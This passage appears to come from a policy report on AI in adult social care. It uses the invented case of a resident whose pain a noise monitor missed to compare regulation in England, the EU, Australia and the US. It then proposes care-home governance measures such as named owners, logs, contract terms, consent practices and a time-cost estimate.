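These weaknesses multiply. Suppose the carer looks in on 20% of the settled residents who are in pain, recognises the pain in half of them, and gets a nurse to act in 80% of the cases she reports. The share of cases that her review catches is

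0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8%

If nurses acted on every report, the figure would rise only to 10%. The home would have to improve all three steps to make review a serious safeguard.

*Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) summarises discussions with suppliers, sector bodies and councils, including a 54-person session. Participants widely supported keeping a human in the loop, but asked what meaningful review looks like in a busy workplace. They also worried that an AI summary can shape a professional's judgment even when she remains formally accountable for the decision. The paper is a briefing, not formal research, but the concern fits what happened when Austrian care workers approved polished drafts with few edits.

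In *AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Long-Term Care*, Lukkien, Stolwijk and colleagues asked 24 Dutch care professionals what responsible use of AI would require. Their answers included introducing more advanced functions gradually, as staff gain trust and experience, and countering bias and narrow perspectives. Two thirds of the participants had a formal role in promoting digital technology at work, so typical carers might need a slower introduction than this group had in mind.

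A home that relies on human review should be able to state how many AI outputs each reviewer receives per shift, what other information she can see, and what happens when she disagrees with an output. If it can't, the review mainly determines who is blamed for errors.

### Rules in four places

| Place | Main rules for homes | Rules on AI | Must anyone show that residents benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
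| England | Standards of care that CQC enforces | Non-binding guidance | No |
| EU | Each country's care law | The AI Act | No, though makers of medical devices must show clinical benefit |
| Australia | Aged Care Act 2024 | None aimed at care homes | No, though homes report residents' quality of life |
| US | Federal nursing home regulations | Some state laws, mostly about disclosure | No, though homes must support residents' wellbeing |

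The exceptions in the last column matter, but none requires a home to find out whether a particular system makes its residents better off.

### The UK

CQC doesn't assess or approve AI products. Its *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* says it applies its usual regulations instead, including those on dignity, consent, safe equipment and good governance. CQC expects providers to monitor what AI systems produce, investigate when something goes wrong and have clear ways of dealing with harm. It also acknowledges that accountability and liability can be unclear. An inspector could criticise Ruth's home under these rules for dropping night checks without a replacement, but only after an inspection, and many English homes wait years for a new rating.

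The MHRA regulates medical devices, including software that counts as one. Its *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) announced that ministers had accepted in full the commission's plan for regulating AI in healthcare. The plan may do little to regulate a noise monitor. Care England's *Wrap-Up of the Ethics in AI Summit at Oxford University* points out that many AI systems in social care fall outside the device rules and therefore get less scrutiny.

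The government's September guidance refers readers to the Oxford project for help with ethics and states that there is little evidence so far that generative AI can produce truly personalised care plans. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), which the Department for Education published jointly with the health department in November, sets out the government's position for England. It is non-statutory and mainly for councils, although its principles also apply to other care providers.

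The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), the press release for the November document, stresses time savings. In a pilot in Swindon, an AI tool for social workers cut administrative time by 63% and the average conversation to assess someone's needs from 90 minutes to 30. The release presents this as a gain. Social workers may have spent much of each visit taking notes before the tool was introduced, but the people they assessed also had an hour less to explain what they wanted.

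The Oxford project comes closest to starting with residents. More than 70 people and organisations took part, including care workers and people who use care. They defined responsible use as use that supports values such as independence, choice, dignity and wellbeing, and doesn't undermine, harm or unfairly breach them. Their guidance consists of "I" statements, which residents and staff can use to judge whether a system is being used responsibly, and "we" statements for organisations. In October 2026 the Institute for Ethics in AI welcomed the inclusion of the project's work in official guidance. The white paper had also asked the government to name a body to close the gaps in regulation, but linking to the project's guidance doesn't give any body that job.

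The PSA's *Joint Statement of Intent on Supporting the safe, effective and ethical use* commits ten UK professional regulators to developing shared principles on AI. The principles will cover nurses and social workers, but most care assistants in England aren't on any professional register.

### The EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, puts extra duties on those it classes as high-risk and places few duties on most others. The bans have applied since February 2025. One covers systems that exploit someone's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A companion robot that frightened a confused resident into taking unsafe medicine might fall under it. Another stops employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a home cannot use AI to score carers on how cheerful they sound.

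A care system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a medical device, or part of one, that needs approval from an outside assessor. Or it may have a use on the Act's list, which includes:

- deciding on behalf of a public authority who qualifies for essential care
- assigning work based on workers' behaviour or personal traits
- monitoring workers' performance
- recognising emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice.

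The Act doesn't count pain as an emotion, so software that scores pain from a resident's face is high-risk only if it qualifies as a medical device of the first kind. Ruth's monitor probably isn't high-risk if it only measures loudness, but it probably would be if it analysed her voice for distress. The loudness monitor therefore gets less scrutiny, even though it is worse at detecting that she needs help.

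The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers amended the Act that year to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Homes will then have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The oversight requirement is a better standard for human review than the English guidance offers, though it doesn't explicitly mention time for review.

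Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, will also have to assess a listed system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This would presumably include many care homes. The assessment covers who might be harmed, how, and what the organisation would do about it, but it doesn't have to show that anyone benefits. It also doesn't apply to systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so a home could have to assess software that ranks its carers but not software that scores its residents' pain.

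EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that treat software as a product. Someone injured by a defective system that goes on sale after that date can claim against its developer without proving negligence. In Ruth's case, the claim might depend on whether the label "settled" was misleading.

National rules can also move faster than the Act. Michael (2026) reports in *Residential care services will have to declare where CCTV is being used* that residential care services in Ireland will have to declare where and why they use CCTV, and review the technology they already have.

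### Australia

The Aged Care Act 2024 took effect in November 2025 and begins with a statement of rights. Older people have the right to make their own decisions, including decisions that involve personal risk, to have their privacy respected, and to complain without reprisal. They can't enforce these rights directly in court, but a provider must show the regulator that it understands the rights and has practices to respect them. The Act also requires the people who run a provider to exercise due diligence over residents' safety, which makes it harder for them to blame a supplier.

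The rules on restrictive practices are more specific. A restrictive practice is anything that restricts someone's rights or freedom of movement. A home may generally use one only as a last resort to prevent harm, in the least restrictive form and for the shortest time needed. It must also record the alternatives it tried, get consent from the resident or an authorised substitute, and monitor the results.

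Calling a device a safety sensor doesn't stop it from counting as a restrictive practice, because the definition depends on the device's effect. A silent bed-exit alert may not restrict anyone, but it could become part of a restrictive practice if staff respond by sending the resident back to bed.

Australian homes must report serious incidents, including neglect, to the regulator, and the most serious ones within 24 hours. They also report residents' quality of life every quarter. If the regulator compared those scores before and after homes adopted an AI system, it could start to see whether residents benefit, but the law doesn't require this comparison.

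The regulator follows stricter procedures for its own AI. According to APS AI Tracker's *Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission*, the regulator keeps an internal register of AI uses, assesses each system's risks before using it, and has a procedure for suspending AI. It uses AI models to estimate regulatory risk, but staff make the final decisions. A care home could adopt most of these procedures.

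### The United States

The federal nursing home regulations don't specifically address AI, but they would cover what happened to Ruth. Homes must provide pain management to residents who need it, in line with professional standards and the resident's own goals. They must also provide the care each resident needs to reach or keep the highest practicable wellbeing. This duty is unusually strong, but it applies to care as a whole, so a home doesn't have to show what any one product contributed.

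The regulations also put responsibility on individuals. A registered nurse must sign off each Minimum Data Set assessment as complete, and anyone who knowingly certifies a false one can be fined. A nurse who trusts an inaccurate AI draft in good faith hasn't knowingly certified anything false. The penalty therefore deters fraud but gives her little reason to read the draft closely.

State laws mostly deal with disclosure. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities, including skilled nursing facilities, to label clinical messages written by generative AI and sent to patients. The label isn't needed if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, however quickly. Since January 2026, Texas has required healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. Several states, including Texas, Illinois and Minnesota, let residents put cameras in their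 own rooms if all roommates consent. These camera laws help families watch the home, but they don't cover what the home may do with its own sensors.

### A written objective with a named owner

None of these rules stops a home from doing more. For each system, it can start with a record that fits on one page. Ruth's home might have written this for the noise monitor:

| Entry | What the home records |
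|---|---|
| Objective | Let residents sleep without missing pain, illness or falls |
| What the system measures | Sound in the bedroom, which doesn't show whether someone is in pain |
| Primary beneficiary | The resident |
| Constraint | Staff check every resident for pain during movement at least once a day |
| Paired measure | Pain that staff find each morning in residents the monitor labelled settled |
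| Owner | The deputy manager, who can turn the monitor off |

The daily check would probably have found Ruth's injury on the first morning. The owner should be a named person at the home with the authority to overrule the operator's roll-out plan, since a supplier is unlikely to be neutral about switching off its own product. The Scottish Government's *Interim Guidance on the use of AI in health and social care* (2026) encourages every organisation to have an AI oversight group drawn from several professions. In a small home, this group could be the owner, a nurse, a night carer and a relative, meeting every few months.

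The owner should approve any change to the thresholds, labels or software before it takes effect, except for urgent security fixes. Changes to staffing matter just as much. Ruth's monitor worked the same way throughout, but it became dangerous when the manager removed the visits that made up for its weaknesses.

### Logs and incident reports

A useful log shows what the system produced, which version and settings it used, what staff did next and why. Lacey's contributors worried about unclear boundaries between what a person said, what the AI inferred and what the professional concluded. Separate fields would keep these apart. For Ruth, the fields might read "no sound above the threshold", "settled" and "not visited", which is more informative than "slept well".

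The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for this purpose. Families in England normally have 12 months to complain to the ombudsman, so a home should keep its logs for longer than that. It can delete the sound recordings much sooner, since keeping them would invade residents' privacy for little benefit.

Staff should report near misses as well as injuries. English providers must already notify the Care Quality Commission of injuries that lead to prolonged pain, but a week of untreated arthritis may not count as an injury. The home should also send such cases to the developer. A developer that receives reports from 200 homes could recognise a pattern that is not visible to a home with one quiet resident in pain, and warn the other homes.

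### Contract terms

A home can't examine a system if its supplier treats everything as confidential. The contract should therefore include at least these terms:

- An independent auditor chosen by the home may see the thresholds, test results, logs and any standing instructions, subject to a confidentiality agreement.
- The supplier gives notice of updates that could change results, and the home can delay or reverse them.
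- The supplier promptly tells the home about serious errors found elsewhere.
- The home can take its records with it, in a usable format, when the contract ends.
- The supplier remains liable for faults that only it could have found.

A single home may struggle to get these terms. The Oxford white paper notes that technology companies are often large and national or global, while care providers are often small and local. Trade associations or councils could negotiate standard terms for many homes at once. Suppliers can also sign the Oxford project's pledge, which covers transparency, training and responsible use of data, according to slides by Thorn and Casson, two of the project's leaders. But a pledge doesn't give an auditor the right to see a threshold. The University of Oxford's *Who gets to define care in the age of AI* (2026) describes work on minimum standards that would hold companies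 accountable, which could eventually supply the detail the pledge lacks.

### Consent, objections and complaints

A resident who depends on a home for meals and washing may agree to a sensor because she doesn't want to seem difficult. Lacey's contributors raised this problem and asked for clearer guidance on what people need to understand for their consent to be meaningful. At a minimum, staff should explain what the device records, who sees the results, what it can't detect and what will happen if she refuses.

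Residents must also be able to refuse in practice. CQC expects providers to offer non-digital routes to care where people need them. For the noise monitor, the alternative is a carer who looks in at agreed times, and the home must keep enough night staff to do this. If residents who opt out get slower help, most will stop opting out.

When someone else decides in a resident's best interests, staff should still take her later behaviour into account. If she keeps covering the microphone with a scarf, they should treat that as an objection and review the decision. In a shared room, a microphone that one resident accepts will also record her roommate and both their visitors. Unless the device can reliably avoid recording the others, the home needs the roommate's agreement as well.

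Anyone with a complaint should be able to speak to a person and get a written answer from someone other than the system's owner. The answer should include the relevant log in plain language and explain how to take the complaint outside the home. Care workers need a similar way to complain. In The Care Workers' Charity's *Careworkers guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI* (2024), a group of care workers point out that they and the people they support are the most directly affected by AI in care. A night carer is also likely to be the first to notice when a resident is recorded as "settled" but isn't.

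### The cost in time

Managers may object that all this takes time from residents, and some evidence supports them. *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) reports on a survey of 26 English care leaders, for whom checking AI output had already added administrative work. CQC also lists the extra work of human oversight as a risk of AI. But the care leaders named unclear governance requirements as their greatest obstacle, and many had written their own policies as a result. A good template from a regulator could save most of the time that hundreds of homes waste working out the same rules separately.

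The cost can be estimated for the invented home with 48 residents and eight carers on the day shift:

| Task | Hours per year |
|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing the objective | 6 |
| Approving six changes, at 30 minutes each | 3 |
| Writing 24 incident reports, at 20 minutes each | 8 |
| Discussing consent with 48 residents or relatives, at 20 minutes each | 16 |
| Training 30 staff for an hour each | 30 |
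| Total | 63 |

That is about 13 seconds per resident per day. The home's note-taking tool saved each carer a net 20 minutes a shift, or about 970 hours a year in total, so governing it would use 6% or 7% of the time saved. Governing five systems with no shared training or consent discussions would take about 315 hours. A home with 15 residents would have almost as much to write as one with 48, so small homes have good reason to share templates and use fewer systems.

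The daily pain check would take far more time, 584 hours a year at two minutes per resident, although carers could do much of it while they help people wash and dress. But the check is part of care, and the home owed it to Ruth before it bought the monitor. The home can't afford the monitor if it can pay for it only by skipping the check.
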